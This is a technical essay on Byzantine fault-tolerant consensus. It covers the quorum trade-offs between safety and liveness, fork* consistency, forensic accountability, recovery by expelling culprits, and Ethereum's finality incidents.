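Safety and liveness fail at different numbers of faults, and the quorum size q determines both. Any two quorums in a system of n nodes share at least 2q − n nodes. If every node in that overlap is Byzantine, the two quorums can decide conflicting results, so safety can fail with as few as 2q − n Byzantine nodes. The system stalls when fewer than q nodes vote, which takes at least n − q + 1 silent nodes.

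Dividing by n turns these numbers into fractions. In a large system the extra 1 makes little difference, so a violation needs a fraction

α = 2q/n − 1

of the nodes, and a stall needs a fraction

β = 1 − q/n.

If α is the smallest fraction of lying nodes that can break safety and β is the smallest fraction of silent nodes that can halt the system, then α + 2β = 1 for any quorum size. This is Lewis-Pye's limit for partial synchrony, so no design can avoid the trade-off in that setting. With quorums of two thirds, both fractions are one third. If the quorum grows by one node, an attacker needs two more lying nodes to break safety, but it takes one fewer silent node to halt the system.

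| Nodes | Quorum | Byzantine nodes it can have and stay safe | Faulty nodes it can have and stay live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

In a five-node system with quorums of four, any two quorums share at least three nodes, so two lying nodes cannot split the system, although two silent nodes can still halt it. Frank and colleagues point out that f alone does not justify buying the fifth machine. But that machine protects against two lying nodes and, if nodes fail independently, makes safety violations dozens of times rarer.

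Clients such as the door controller must also wait for three matching replies instead of two. Otherwise, two lying nodes could make them act on a false reply, however large the servers' quorum. Two lying nodes could also still halt the five-node system while continuing to send messages. In the configuration that Frank and colleagues analyse, complaints from two nodes are enough to start a change of leader, so the lying nodes could keep replacing leaders indefinitely.

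*Multi-Threshold Asynchronous Reliable Broadcast and Consensus* has a similar formula for reliable broadcast under asynchrony. It sets separate limits on the faults that the protocol can withstand without losing consistency (t_c), validity (t_v) and termination (t_t). Validity here means that nodes accept the value a correct sender sent. A protocol exists if and only if

max(t_c, t_v) + 2t_t < n.

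Five nodes can therefore keep consistency and validity with two faults and termination with one, since 2 + 2 is less than 5.

Users of the same system can also make different compromises. In *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019), clients choose their own quorum sizes. A client of a four-node system might wait for all four votes. A conflicting result would later need votes from three of those same nodes, so reversing the first result would require three nodes to vote for both. That client has to wait if one node doesn't respond, while a client that accepts three votes does not.

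The same paper distinguishes attackers who want to break safety from attackers who want to stop the service. A thief, for example, can profit from a double payment but gains nothing from an outage. The paper calls nodes controlled by the first kind of attacker "alive-but-corrupt". These nodes keep voting, so if most of the faulty nodes are of this type, a large quorum reduces liveness less than the table suggests.

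Resilience can also grow after a decision. *Strengthened Fault Tolerance in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Replication* (2021) describes protocols in which a committed block gradually becomes harder to reverse while the network is synchronous and few nodes are Byzantine. Similarly, a Bitcoin block becomes more secure as more blocks are added on top of it.

Kouznetsov, Bhattacharjee and Rodrigues (2007), in *Large-Scale Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, argued for quorums well above two thirds. They guessed that only a few nodes are usually faulty, but that a software bug or an attack may occasionally affect almost all of them. If intermediate numbers of faults are rare, it makes sense for a system to run efficiently with few faults, stay consistent even with many, and halt in between. In their example, ten nodes with quorums of nine stay consistent with up to seven faulty nodes but keep making progress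 with at most one.

Kouznetsov and colleagues were thinking of large storage systems that divide their data among many groups of servers. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that one of them exceeds its bound. A group with large quorums would then stop instead of giving conflicting results, like a single machine that can only crash. They proposed assigning each piece of data to two such groups, so that one could take over if the other halted. The work was unfinished, and in their closing slides they asked whether it worked.

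### What a synchronous network allows

If messages always arrive within a known delay, a system can withstand more faults, but how many depends on the clients. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the nodes that produce a log of results from the clients that read it. Clients may watch continuously or connect only now and then, and they may only listen or also relay messages from the nodes to everyone else.

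For nodes that are always online, they found these limits:

| Clients | Only listen | Relay messages |
|---|---|---|
| Watch continuously | safety and liveness limits must add up to less than 100% | 99% for both |
| Connect now and then | safety and liveness limits must add up to less than 100% | 99% for safety and 49% for liveness, or the reverse |

Here 99% stands for any fraction short of all the nodes, and 49% for any fraction below half.

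Clients that only listen are vulnerable because lying nodes can tell each of them something different. Suppose a system has to stay live when 40% of its nodes are faulty. The other 60% must then be able to convince a client by themselves. If that 60% are lying, they can convince two clients of conflicting logs, so safety can hold only while fewer than 60% are lying. Under partial synchrony, the same liveness limit would reduce the safety limit from 60% to 20%.

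Lewis-Pye also gives a sum of 1 as the limit under synchrony. Under his definition, a client must be able to verify a result from a set of messages alone, without knowing when they arrived. This requirement rules out the methods that relaying clients use.

Relaying clients can protect themselves with what Sridhar and colleagues call a freezing protocol. A client that receives a certified log forwards it to everyone, waits for the maximum delay, and accepts the log only if no conflicting one has arrived. By the time any client accepts a log, all the others have received it and will refuse any conflicting log. Liars can freeze the system by certifying two conflicting logs, but they cannot make clients disagree. If two door controllers used this protocol during the two-liar attack, they would discover the conflicting certificates before either acted.

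The blockchain software Tendermint already does something similar. Its client "panics" when it detects two confirmed blocks at the same height, but by then it may have accepted one of them. To fix this, Sridhar and colleagues say, the client would only have to wait out the maximum delay before confirming a block and stay online after a panic to relay the evidence.

Clients can get the reverse combination, liveness with up to 99% of nodes faulty and safety with up to 49%, by adding a request to their own logs if the nodes fail to process it in time.

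A client that connects only now and then cannot have both limits at or above one half. Suppose the nodes split into two equal halves that ignored each other from the start and each produced its own log. A client that connects later sees two logs with equal support and cannot tell which half was honest. A client that had watched and relayed messages all along would know which messages arrived on time.

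If honest nodes may go offline, clients that connect only occasionally can no longer have both 99% safety and 49% liveness, because they can't tell dishonest nodes that stay silent from honest nodes that are offline. Under partial synchrony, the type of client makes no difference. The freezing protocol therefore depends on messages arriving within the assumed delay limit. If a conflicting certificate arrives after the wait is over, the client has already accepted its log.

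### Limiting the damage between f + 1 and 2f faults

Li and Mazières extended Castro and Liskov's protocol to provide a weaker guarantee that still holds after ordinary safety fails. Their protocol, BFT2F, uses 3f + 1 servers with quorums of 2f + 1, and with up to f faults it provides the same safety and liveness as Castro and Liskov's. With f + 1 to 2f faults, it may stop. If it continues, the faulty servers cannot invent requests, and they can break consistency only within limits that Li and Mazières call fork* consistency.

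The two-liar attack produces a fork, in which the servers present two conflicting histories. Liars can take part in both branches, but each correct server takes part in only one. Fork consistency, an earlier and stricter model, forbids the branches from ever rejoining. If one request from an honest client appears in two histories, everything before it must be identical in both. Two clients that can see each other's latest requests therefore know they have seen the same past.

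Fork* consistency allows the branches to share one request from each client after they split. More exactly, if two accepted histories contain the same two requests from a correct client, those requests appear in the same order in both, and the histories are identical up to the earlier request.

Li and Mazières allowed this exception so that a client could complete each operation with a single message. They proved that an asynchronous system that stays live with f faults cannot also guarantee fork consistency with more than f if each operation uses only one round of communication between client and servers. A client may not know about requests that others are making at the same moment, so its message cannot stop faulty servers from placing its request after one history on one server and after a different history on another. With two rounds, the client could first ask for the current history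 and then sign a request tied to it. But the servers would have to wait between the two messages, and a client that crashed then could block all the others.

BFT2F detects a fork one request later instead. Clients sign their requests with public-key signatures, which the servers cannot forge. They wait for 2f + 1 matching replies, whereas Castro and Liskov's clients need only f + 1, so with up to 2f liars at least one reply comes from a correct server. Each server also keeps a digest of its entire history, which it updates with every request:

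H_n = D(D(m_n) ∘ H_(n−1)).

Here m_n is the nth request, D is a cryptographic hash function, and ∘ joins two strings. Each reply includes the current digest, and the client repeats it in its next request. A correct server ignores a request whose digest differs from the one in its last reply to that client.

Suppose servers 1 and 2 are correct, servers 3 and 4 are lying, and all four have processed request 1 from a client. Servers 3 and 4 then fork the log by showing request 2 only to server 1 and request 3 only to server 2, each as the second entry. The client sends request 4 with the digest it received after request 1, and both branches accept it because their histories match up to that point. The client gets matching replies from servers 1, 3 and 4 and adopts their digest. When it sends request 5 with that digest, server 2 ignores it because its own history has request 3 in place of request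 2. From then on, servers 3 and 4 can include this client's requests in only one branch.

This makes it possible to audit the system. Every client issues a request at regular intervals, and an auditor checks that each client can see the others' latest requests. If they can, the system never violated consistency up to the previous audit. Without such checks, 2f lying servers could split the system into as many as f + 1 branches, each containing one correct server.

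In Li and Mazières' tests on four servers, an empty request took 2.24 milliseconds with BFT2F and 1.03 with the original protocol. Most of the slowdown came from attaching server-signed records of the digests to requests and replies. A more realistic test, which included unpacking and compiling a software package on a replicated file system, took 28% longer with BFT2F, 17.5 seconds instead of 13.7. An ordinary file server without replication took 8.3 seconds, so replication accounted for more than half of BFT2F's slowdown relative to that server. Li and Mazières call the slowdown from BFT2F modest, which seems fair for the file system but not for a service that mostly handles tiny requests.

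The protection ends at 2f lying servers because a quorum has 2f + 1 members. With 2f + 1 lying servers, a quorum may contain no correct server, and the lying servers can certify anything. A larger quorum would always include a correct server, but if f servers were silent, only 2f + 1 would be left, too few to form it. Protecting against 2f + 1 lying servers therefore means giving up liveness in some cases with f or fewer faults.

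Designers can still make that exchange. Li and Mazières describe a general version of BFT2F with quorums of x + 1 servers, where x is at least 2f. It maintains fork* consistency with up to x lying servers, full consistency with up to 2x − 3f lying servers, and liveness with up to 3f − x faults. BFT2F itself sets x to 2f. If x is 3f, every quorum contains all the servers, so the system stays fully consistent as long as one server is correct, but one unresponsive server can stop it.

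### When a weaker guarantee is worth having

For the door system, fork* consistency is almost as good as full consistency. An intruder who controlled two servers could delay a card's cancellation and keep using the card. The intruder could also make these visits appear in only one correct server's log. But the intruder could not open doors that the card had never opened, or enter without leaving a trace. Within hours or days, people would probably notice that new cards worked on some doors and not on others. The administrators could then repair the servers, merge the logs and apply the missing cancellations. Cancellations are often late anyway, because people do not always report a lost card at once.

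Suppose a customer with $1,000 in a bank account controls two of the bank's four servers and splits the system so that two branch offices see different histories. Under fork consistency, the customer can withdraw the $1,000 at the first office and again at the second, so the bank loses $1,000. Fork* consistency allows a larger theft. After the first withdrawal, the customer deposits the $1,000 at the second office and makes the deposit appear in both histories. The first office now shows a balance of $1,000 and the second shows $2,000. The customer can withdraw both balances, so the bank loses $2,000.

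A fork would be worse still in railway signalling, where two trains could collide if each half of the system tracked half the trains and controlled half the signals. Li and Mazières suggest adding a trusted device that increments a counter every few seconds through the replicated service. An alarm sounds on any train where the counter stops changing. To suppress the alarms, an attacker would have to compromise either the device or another f servers. Because fork* consistency allows one increment to appear in both branches, detection could take twice as long as under fork consistency.

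Sheng and colleagues object that BFT2F's weaker guarantee does not prevent common attacks such as double spending, in which someone pays two people with the same money. Li and Mazières' bank example supports this objection. In a payment system, the damage is done as soon as two recipients act on conflicting histories, and neither may be willing to return the goods or the money. The evidence left by a fork may help identify the liars, but it does not reverse the payments. The objection is much weaker for the door system, where late cancellations can be applied and the harm is usually limited.

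### A wrong result or a halt

The right quorum size depends on whether a wrong result or a halt would do more harm. Li and Mazières think that for most applications an outage is less harmful than arbitrary behaviour. A bank can turn customers away for an hour more easily than it can recover stolen cash, so it has good reason to use larger quorums and make its clients wait for more matching replies. If a wrong result would do little harm and an outage would do a lot, two-thirds quorums are the better choice, perhaps with fork* consistency to limit the damage.

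The comparison should also account for how often each kind of failure happens. Silent nodes are far more common than lying ones. If a bank required all ten of its servers to vote, every routine restart would cause an outage. Quorums of eight would tolerate two absent servers and still withstand five lying ones.

A halt is preferable only if the equipment that depends on the system is safe without it. Railway signals should turn red when they lose contact with the servers. A laboratory door can stay locked, but people must be able to get out during a fire, so the exit should not depend on a quorum. The aircraft that SIFT was designed for could not fly without their computers, so a halt was as dangerous as a wrong command, and a larger quorum would not have helped.

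## How to detect that the bound was exceeded, and recover

A node cannot count the faulty nodes around it, and it may detect nothing wrong when there are too many. In the two-liar attack on the door system, servers 1 and 2 each hold a certificate that looks normal, and only someone who has both certificates can detect the violation.

Detection therefore depends on comparing certificates held by different nodes. Sheng and colleagues suggest having a client periodically ask every node for its results and compare them, while Lewis-Pye has the nodes forward certified results to one another. An attacker who can keep servers 1 and 2 from communicating can delay either method. Comparing logs would also miss an intruder who leaves the logs alone and only sends false replies to a door controller. Detecting those replies would require the controllers to keep the signed replies they act on, so that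 someone can check them against the logs.

### Votes that convict their signers

Conflicting certificates also identify faulty nodes. With quorums of 2f + 1 among 3f + 1 nodes, any two certificates share at least f + 1 signers. If the conflicting votes were cast under the same leader, every shared signer is faulty, and its two conflicting signatures prove it. In the door system, the shared signers are servers 3 and 4. A protocol is accountable if a safety violation always leaves such evidence, which anyone can check without trusting any of the nodes.

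The votes need digital signatures to serve as evidence. Castro and Liskov also described a faster version of their protocol that uses message authentication codes, which sender and receiver compute with a shared secret key. Server 1 can tell that a vote came from server 3, but it can't prove this to anyone else because it could have produced the same code itself. Sheng and colleagues show that in this version nobody can prove that any particular node lied, even if all the correct nodes hand over their records. Threshold signatures, which merge many votes into one short signature, cause a similar problem because they hide who signed, so Sheng and colleagues replace them with combined signatures that list the signers.

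### Violations across a change of leader

When the two-liar attack uses a change of leader, the evidence is harder to find because no server votes twice under the same leader. But servers 3 and 4 signed votes to commit the cancellation, then concealed those votes in signed reports to the new leader, so the proof is the first certificate together with those reports.

Castro and Liskov's protocol requires a new leader to send those reports along with its proposal, so one correct server that kept the message can supply the proof. The investigator has to find the first change of leader after which a conflicting proposal won a quorum, because after that, correct servers may legitimately switch to the new result and their later votes are not evidence of a fault.

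HotStuff, a later protocol, reduces traffic by having a new leader pass on only the most recent certificate, so the evidence must come from the votes. A liar votes to commit the cancellation and later votes for the swipe, relying on a certificate too old to justify the change. Whether anyone can prove this depends on what each vote contains, which doesn't affect the protocol's normal safety. If each vote includes the age of the certificate it relied on, the votes are enough. If it includes only a hash of the certificate, the investigator must also find the matching proposal. If it includes neither, liars can refuse to reveal which proposal they voted for.

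Sheng and colleagues describe this forensic support with three numbers. The largest number of faulty nodes for which the proof is guaranteed is m, the number of correct nodes whose records the investigator may need is k, and the number of culprits the proof identifies is d. For systems of 3f + 1 nodes, they found:

| Protocol | m | k | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro and Liskov's, with signatures | 2f | 1 | f + 1 |
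| HotStuff, votes state the certificate's age | 2f | 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff, votes contain a hash | 2f | f + 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff, votes contain neither | f + 1 | 2f | 1 |
| Castro and Liskov's, with authentication codes | f + 1 | 2f | 0 |
| Algorand | f + 1 | 2f | 0 |

In the last three rows, f + 1 is the fewest faults that can break safety, which leaves 2f correct nodes, so these are the most favourable conditions for an investigator. Algorand, a blockchain protocol run by randomly chosen committees, fails the test because its nodes can change their value when expected votes do not arrive. Attackers can exploit this by withholding votes from some nodes, and an outsider cannot tell whether the attackers sent nothing or the recipients are lying about what they received.

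The limit is 2f because 2f + 1 faulty nodes can form a quorum by themselves, so the certificate that would prove them faulty may never reach a correct node. LibraBFT, the version of HotStuff built for the Diem cryptocurrency, removes this limit with a small design change. Each block contains the certificate it relies on, and nodes must receive the whole block before they vote. Any correct node that accepted the conflicting block therefore has the evidence, and the proof still works with as many as n − 2 faulty nodes.

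Sheng and colleagues also built a tool for Diem that stores certificates at each node and lets a client search them for conflicts. To test it, they ran two copies of some nodes under the same identity. In a four-node example, they duplicated two nodes and split the network so that each half contained one copy of each duplicated node and one correct node. Each half had the three votes it needed to commit its own block, as in the two-liar attack.

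Tendermint, which many blockchains use, has only part of this protection. According to *SoK*, it can identify the nodes responsible for a violation if they signed conflicting votes in the same round, but not if the violation spans several rounds. In a violation that spans rounds, a node commits itself to one block and later supports another without the votes that would justify the switch. Developers call this "amnesia", and Tendermint does not punish it. A 2022 proposal would add information to each vote so that amnesia shows up as a double vote, but nobody has yet fully specified the proposal or proved that it works.

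### Why smaller systems leave less evidence

Synchronous protocols can tolerate f Byzantine faults with only 2f + 1 nodes, but when they fail they expose at most one culprit. Sheng and colleagues prove this by dividing the nodes into groups P and Q, with f members each, and a single node R.

The protocol has to work if all of P or all of Q crashes, so P and R must be able to reach a decision without Q, and Q and R must be able to reach one without P. Suppose Q and R are faulty. R helps P decide on the swipe while Q stays silent, and Q and R separately produce a record in which they decide on the cancellation while P stays silent. An investigator who collects every record finds that P's records show Q as silent and Q's records show P as silent. The records would be identical if P and R had been the faulty ones. The investigator can be certain only that R is faulty, because only R took part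 in both decisions.

This is a disadvantage of using 2f + 1 nodes instead of 3f + 1. It may not matter if an operator can inspect the machines directly, but it matters a lot if the system must expel or fine culprits automatically.

Crash-tolerant systems can also gain some accountability without switching to a Byzantine protocol. Tang and colleagues modified Raft so that the leader signs each log entry, together with a hash that links it to the previous one, and followers sign their acknowledgements. After a safety violation, an auditor who collects the nodes' records can always identify at least one Byzantine node. No method could guarantee identifying more, because one Byzantine node is enough to break Raft. In their benchmark, the modified version reached 87.8% of Raft's peak throughput, with 46% (44 milliseconds) higher latency. In a prototype digital currency running across a wide-area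 network, throughput fell by only about 2%. This overhead seems reasonable for an organization that cannot easily replace Raft, although the modification does not prevent the violation.

### Expelling the culprits and restarting

An administrator could use the proofs to remove the guilty nodes by hand. Lewis-Pye describes a procedure that works with any accountable protocol and lets the nodes do this themselves. The protocol runs normally until a node discovers conflicting certificates. That node stops, sends all the other nodes a signed copy of its log, and begins recovery. Since nodes forward what they receive, the other correct nodes soon do the same.

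Some nodes may hold proofs that others have not seen, so the nodes must now agree on whom to expel. They must also agree on which log to continue from. They take turns as leader in a random order. The leader proposes a list of culprits, with the proofs, and a starting log. This log must be the longest history that more than half of the unlisted nodes reported. A simple majority of the unlisted nodes must vote for the proposal to pass it. These nodes then restart the original protocol without the culprits.

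How much this helps depends on how many liars remain. In a protocol with two-thirds quorums, a violation exposes at least a third of all nodes. Expelling them leaves two thirds, and the attacker needs a third of those, or 2/9 of the original total, to break safety again. An attacker therefore needs

1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9

of the original nodes to cause a second violation. Suppose a system has 90 nodes and the attacker controls 49. The first violation costs the attacker at least 30 of them, and the 19 that remain are less than a third of the remaining 60. With 50 nodes to begin with, the attacker would have had 20 left and could have struck again.

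If x_r is the smallest fraction of the nodes that r recoveries expel, then x_0 = 0 and

x_(r+1) = x_r + (1 − x_r)/3.

This gives 1/3, 5/9 and 19/27. The procedure stops working at two thirds, so the limit of two violations does not hold for an attacker with between two thirds and 19/27 (about 70%) of the nodes. An attacker with 60 of the 90 nodes would still control 30 of the 60 left after the first expulsion, so correct nodes would not have a majority in the recovery vote.

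Lewis-Pye proves that no other procedure can raise this cap while still limiting how much history an attack can undo. This is probably because a system that stays live when almost a third of its nodes are silent must accept results signed by the other two thirds. If all of those nodes are malicious, they can produce an alternative history of any length at any time.

### The time limit and the rollback

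Recovery also needs a timing assumption that partial synchrony does not provide. Throughout the procedure, messages must arrive within a known limit, Δ*. Δ* can be much longer than the usual delay, which might be a few hundred milliseconds, to allow time for communication by other channels during an attack. If messages take longer than Δ*, the system keeps its ordinary guarantees for up to f faults, but recovery may fail.

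Recovery discards some results that users had treated as final, but Lewis-Pye limits the loss to results from the last 2Δ*. When a node accepts a result, its certificate takes at most Δ* to reach the others, and if one of them has found a conflict, its report takes at most another Δ* to return. A result that has stood for 2Δ* without such a report is therefore in every correct node's log. Correct nodes form a majority of the voters in the recovery, so the starting log must contain that result.

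With a Δ* of one hour, a shop could release cheap goods at once, but a bank would be wise to wait two hours before paying out a large sum. If the first recovery leader is correct, all correct nodes finish within 10Δ*, or ten hours here. Each faulty leader before the first correct one can add another eight hours. A smaller Δ* would shorten all these times but make it more likely that an attacker could exceed the limit. Better design cannot avoid the rollback, since Lewis-Pye proves that it must grow in proportion to Δ*. No procedure can limit the rollback under pure partial synchrony.

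Expulsion also makes the system smaller. If the four door servers expel servers 3 and 4, the remaining two can agree but cannot tolerate another fault. And if a software error caused the double votes, the remaining servers may contain the same error.

*BlueBottle* (Vander Vos, Sonnino and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast core of roughly 100 nodes and several hundred guards, which include the core nodes. The core tolerates less than a fifth of its members being Byzantine in exchange for finalizing transactions in two message delays instead of three. The guards watch for conflicting blocks and stalls, agree on a list of at least f + 1 guilty core nodes (where f is the number of Byzantine nodes the core can tolerate), exclude them and restart the core. Clients who wait for four message delays receive a checkpoint that stays safe while fewer than 60% of the core nodes are signing conflicting messages.

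Voting power in this system depends on stake, the money that node operators deposit. The guards need more than half of all stake to be honest, but an attacker could hold just under half and put all of it in the core. To keep the attacker below 60% of the core, the core must hold about five sixths of all stake, since 1/2 divided by 5/6 is 3/5. The guards outside the core therefore add many independent observers but only about a sixth of the stake. Vander Vos and colleagues implemented the core and found that it finalized 20–25% faster than an earlier protocol, but speed in normal operation is weak evidence of how well the recovery would work.

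### Proving that nodes stayed silent

A node that stops the system by refusing to vote leaves no signed evidence of its fault. A missing vote may mean the node withheld it or the network lost it. Liveness also requires only that requests complete eventually, so at any given moment a stalled system might still recover.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Accountable Liveness*, deal with the second difficulty by setting a deadline for each transaction. For the first, they assume that over any sufficiently long interval, the network is unreliable for at most a fraction x of the time. They prove that a protocol with the standard one-third bounds under partial synchrony can hold nodes accountable for a stall if and only if

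x < 1/2 and fewer than half the nodes are faulty.

If half the nodes could be faulty, each half could report the other as silent. Correct nodes might also appear faulty as often as the faulty ones do if the network could be unreliable half the time.

Their protocol modifies Tendermint. Nodes continually broadcast signed records of the messages they have received, and longer waits between steps let each node work out which votes the others should have cast. In every round, a node whose pending transactions have all gone through casts an extra vote to say so. When too few of these votes appear for long enough, the nodes use the records to decide which nodes were at fault.

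To simplify, suppose that every round has a correct leader. In a reliable round that makes no progress, a majority blames at least n/3 faulty nodes and no correct ones. In an unreliable round, a majority may also blame correct nodes. Since most rounds are reliable, any node that a majority blames in more than half of the rounds must be faulty. But the faulty nodes could take turns being silent and use the unreliable rounds to shift blame, so that a majority blames none of them in more than half of the rounds.

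The protocol therefore discards suspicious rounds. Fewer than n/2 nodes are faulty, so the lists of blamed nodes from any two reliable rounds must have at least

n/3 + n/3 − n/2 = n/6

names in common. The protocol keeps a round only if its list contains at least n/3 names and shares at least n/6 of them with the lists from half of the rounds or more. Every reliable round passes. An unreliable round can pass only by sharing n/6 names with some reliable round, which means that it too blames at least n/6 faulty nodes. Reliable rounds are still the majority, so the average kept round blames at least n/4 faulty nodes. There are fewer than n/2 faulty nodes to share this blame, so at least one of them must appear in more than half of the kept rounds.

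A refined version identifies more culprits. If the network is unreliable a third of the time and the protocol allows for 40% of nodes being faulty, this version can identify nearly 27% of all nodes as culprits. The recovery procedure can then expel them, just as it expels nodes that voted twice. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden see their results as a foundation for cruder methods already in use, such as Ethereum's inactivity leak.

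Silence is weaker evidence than a double vote. Two conflicting signatures prove guilt however the network behaved, but silence proves it only if the assumptions about timing and the number of dishonest nodes were true. Proof from silence is also slow. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden consider an interval of tens of hours plausible for the internet, so a stall could last more than a day before anyone can prove who caused it.

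*SoK* points out further drawbacks. Tendermint normally moves to the next step as soon as enough votes arrive, but the modified version always waits for fixed periods, and each round lasts twelve times the assumed maximum delay. Broadcasting the records also adds traffic, which nobody has yet tried to minimize. The protocol can also raise false alarms because it assumes that one block can hold all pending transactions. If a long backlog builds up, correct nodes withhold their extra votes, and the system reports a stall while it is still making progress. *SoK* suggests that nodes should withhold the vote only when a transaction has passed its deadline. The protocol is evidence that accountability for stalls is possible, but it is not ready to adopt until someone builds and tests it on a working blockchain.

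Liars can also stay silent towards only some of the nodes. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single liar who ignores at most f correct nodes cannot be distinguished from an honest node. The ignored nodes will complain, but to everyone else this looks the same as f liars falsely accusing an honest node. The paper's protocol, which also modifies Tendermint, can convict a node that ignores f + 1 or more correct nodes, provided the network is synchronous. After each vote, the nodes publish signed lists of the votes they received and challenge one another to produce votes they claim to have.

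Cheng and colleagues require accusations from more than half of all nodes before they treat a node as guilty. In their experiments with 2% of messages lost, this rule falsely accused 0.002% of honest nodes. Requiring only f + 1 accusations raised that to 91.2%. Anyone who builds an automatic penalty for silence should therefore test it on a network that loses messages, because a rule that seems safe in theory may punish nearly all honest nodes.

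### Returning to normal without finding the culprits

Dijkstra introduced self-stabilization in 1974. Designers of a self-stabilizing system assume that temporary faults may have left memory, counters and messages in any state, and prove that the system will return to correct behaviour once those faults stop. The system does not try to identify faulty nodes or prove what went wrong.

*Loosely-self-stabilizing Byzantine-tolerant Binary Consensus for Signature-free Message-passing Systems* (2021) gives the formal condition. Every run R must consist of a finite recovery period R′ followed by a part that obeys the specification for ever:

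R = R′ ∘ R_legal.

A proof that a system is self-stabilizing has two parts. Convergence means that the recovery period, R′, always ends, and closure means that the system then stays correct. The program code must survive intact. The usual measure of quality is the length of R′. During R′ the system guarantees nothing, so an access-control system, for example, might open doors for anyone.

*Self-stabilizing Byzantine- and Intrusion-tolerant Consensus* (2021) describes a protocol that recovers from temporary faults, including a temporary breach of the one-third limit on faulty nodes. An ordinary Byzantine protocol does not guarantee this recovery. If five of twelve nodes misbehave for a minute and then return to normal, the number of faulty nodes is back within the bound, but the stored state may still be corrupted. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine-tolerant Recycling* (2023) gives the example of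 a counter that a single temporary fault pushes close to its maximum. A protocol that relies on the counter never running out could then fail long after the fault has gone.

Combining the two kinds of protection is difficult. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Agreement* (2009) explains that classic Byzantine protocols cannot start from an arbitrary state, while self-stabilizing ones usually cannot withstand permanent faults. Byzantine nodes can also keep interfering while the others try to recover, and some early combined protocols could take exponential time. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) describes a synchronous system that works with slightly less than a third of its nodes Byzantine, even if temporary faults continue indefinitely and strike up to about a sixth of the nodes in every round.

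Self-stabilization suits faults that go away by themselves or that operators can repair, such as corrupted memory. It does not help against an intruder who keeps control of more than a third of the nodes, because the system can recover only once enough nodes behave correctly again. Expelling the intruder's nodes can work in that case. A return to correct behaviour also does not restore lost information. If a fault erases a card's cancellation from all four door servers, the cancelled card will still open the door even if the servers soon agree again on every request.

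## Incidents in which systems approached or passed the bound

Ethereum, a public blockchain, runs a voting protocol with two-thirds quorums on thousands of machines. Its developers publish detailed reports when the voting goes wrong. These reports cover one fault that stayed within the bound, two that stopped decisions for up to an hour, and one on a test network in which most voters endorsed an invalid block.

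Voting power on Ethereum comes from stake, the amount of the network's currency, ether (ETH), that validators have deposited. Each validator is an account with a deposit of at least 32 ETH, and one node may run thousands of validators. The protocol divides time into 12-second slots, each with room for one block, and groups 32 slots into an epoch of about six minutes. In every epoch the validators vote on a checkpoint, which needs votes from two thirds of all stake, as Thiery (2023) explains in *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality*. Developers call a checkpoint with that support "justified", and it normally becomes final once the next checkpoint, built on top of it, is also justified. Validators that sign conflicting votes lose part of their deposit and have to leave, a penalty called slashing.

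Every Ethereum node runs two programs: a consensus client, which handles the voting, and an execution client, which checks transactions. Several teams write competing versions of each from a common specification. A bug in one client can make all the nodes that run it fail at once, so a single bug can affect that client's entire share of the stake. *Client diversity*, a guide on Ethereum's website, warns that a bug in a consensus client run by over a third of the nodes could stop finality, and that a bug in one run by two thirds could finalize an invalid chain.

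The second figure is higher than the one-third safety bound because that bound allows for attackers, who can vote for both sides of a split. Nodes that share a bug usually vote the same way, so they need a quorum of their own to finalize anything.

### December 2025: a quarter of the votes go missing

On 4 December 2025, shortly after an upgrade called Fusaka, nearly every node running the consensus client Prysm became overloaded. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, traces the overload to votes from nodes that had probably fallen behind. These votes referred to a block from the previous epoch. To check one, Prysm replayed old blocks to rebuild the state of the chain as the lagging node would have seen it. Some nodes tried to process votes for the same checkpoint more than 700 times at once.

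Participation fell as low as 75%. Over 42 epochs, 248 of 1,344 slots had no block, and validators missed about 382 ETH in rewards. Finality continued because participation stayed above two thirds, but the margin shrank to about eight percentage points. *Client diversity* had estimated Prysm's share at 31% in October. If that estimate was right and all those validators had stopped voting, participation would have been within about three percentage points of the limit.

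Prysm's developers learned of the problem at about 3:30 UTC. An hour later, they told users to fix it by restarting with a different setting, which the installed version already contained. By 7:12, participation was above 95%.

The fault also cut off the outside firms that normally assemble about 90% of Ethereum's blocks, although they were working properly and had not caused it. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) describes how consensus clients dropped these firms automatically when too many slots were empty, because the clients could not detect whether the firms were responsible. Validators had to assemble blocks themselves until the network stabilized.

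### May 2023: finality stops twice

Nearly the same flaw had caused worse trouble two and a half years earlier. On the evening of 11 May 2023, many validators broadcast valid votes for old blocks, as some consensus clients do when their execution client stops responding. Prysm and another client, Teku, used up their computing power rebuilding old states to check those votes. Participation fell to 40.9%, and finality stopped for four epochs, or about 25 minutes. The next day, participation fell to 30.7%, which Offchain Labs calls the lowest of any epoch on the main network up to then, and finality stopped for about an hour.

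Prysm had only about 33% of the network, so its validators alone cannot account for the 69% of votes that were missing. Teku's share explains some of the difference. Knock-on effects probably explain much of the rest, since as many as 21 of the 32 slots in an epoch had no block, and healthy validators had trouble sending and receiving votes in time. A client's share of the network is therefore a starting estimate of the damage its failure can cause, and that estimate can be too low.

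Lighthouse, a rival consensus client, kept working because it discarded the troublesome votes. Offchain Labs concedes that this was the better choice that day, but says it would have been worse if the chain had really split, because nodes would then have needed those votes to find the right branch. The network kept producing some blocks because its clients responded differently to the same input.

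Most users would hardly have noticed the loss of finality, because Ethereum keeps adding blocks when it cannot finalize them. Thiery found that the median wait for a transaction to enter a block rose from 6.65 seconds to 12.4 seconds in the second incident, with no significant rise in fees. An exchange that waits for finality before paying out would have been unable to pay out for the full hour.

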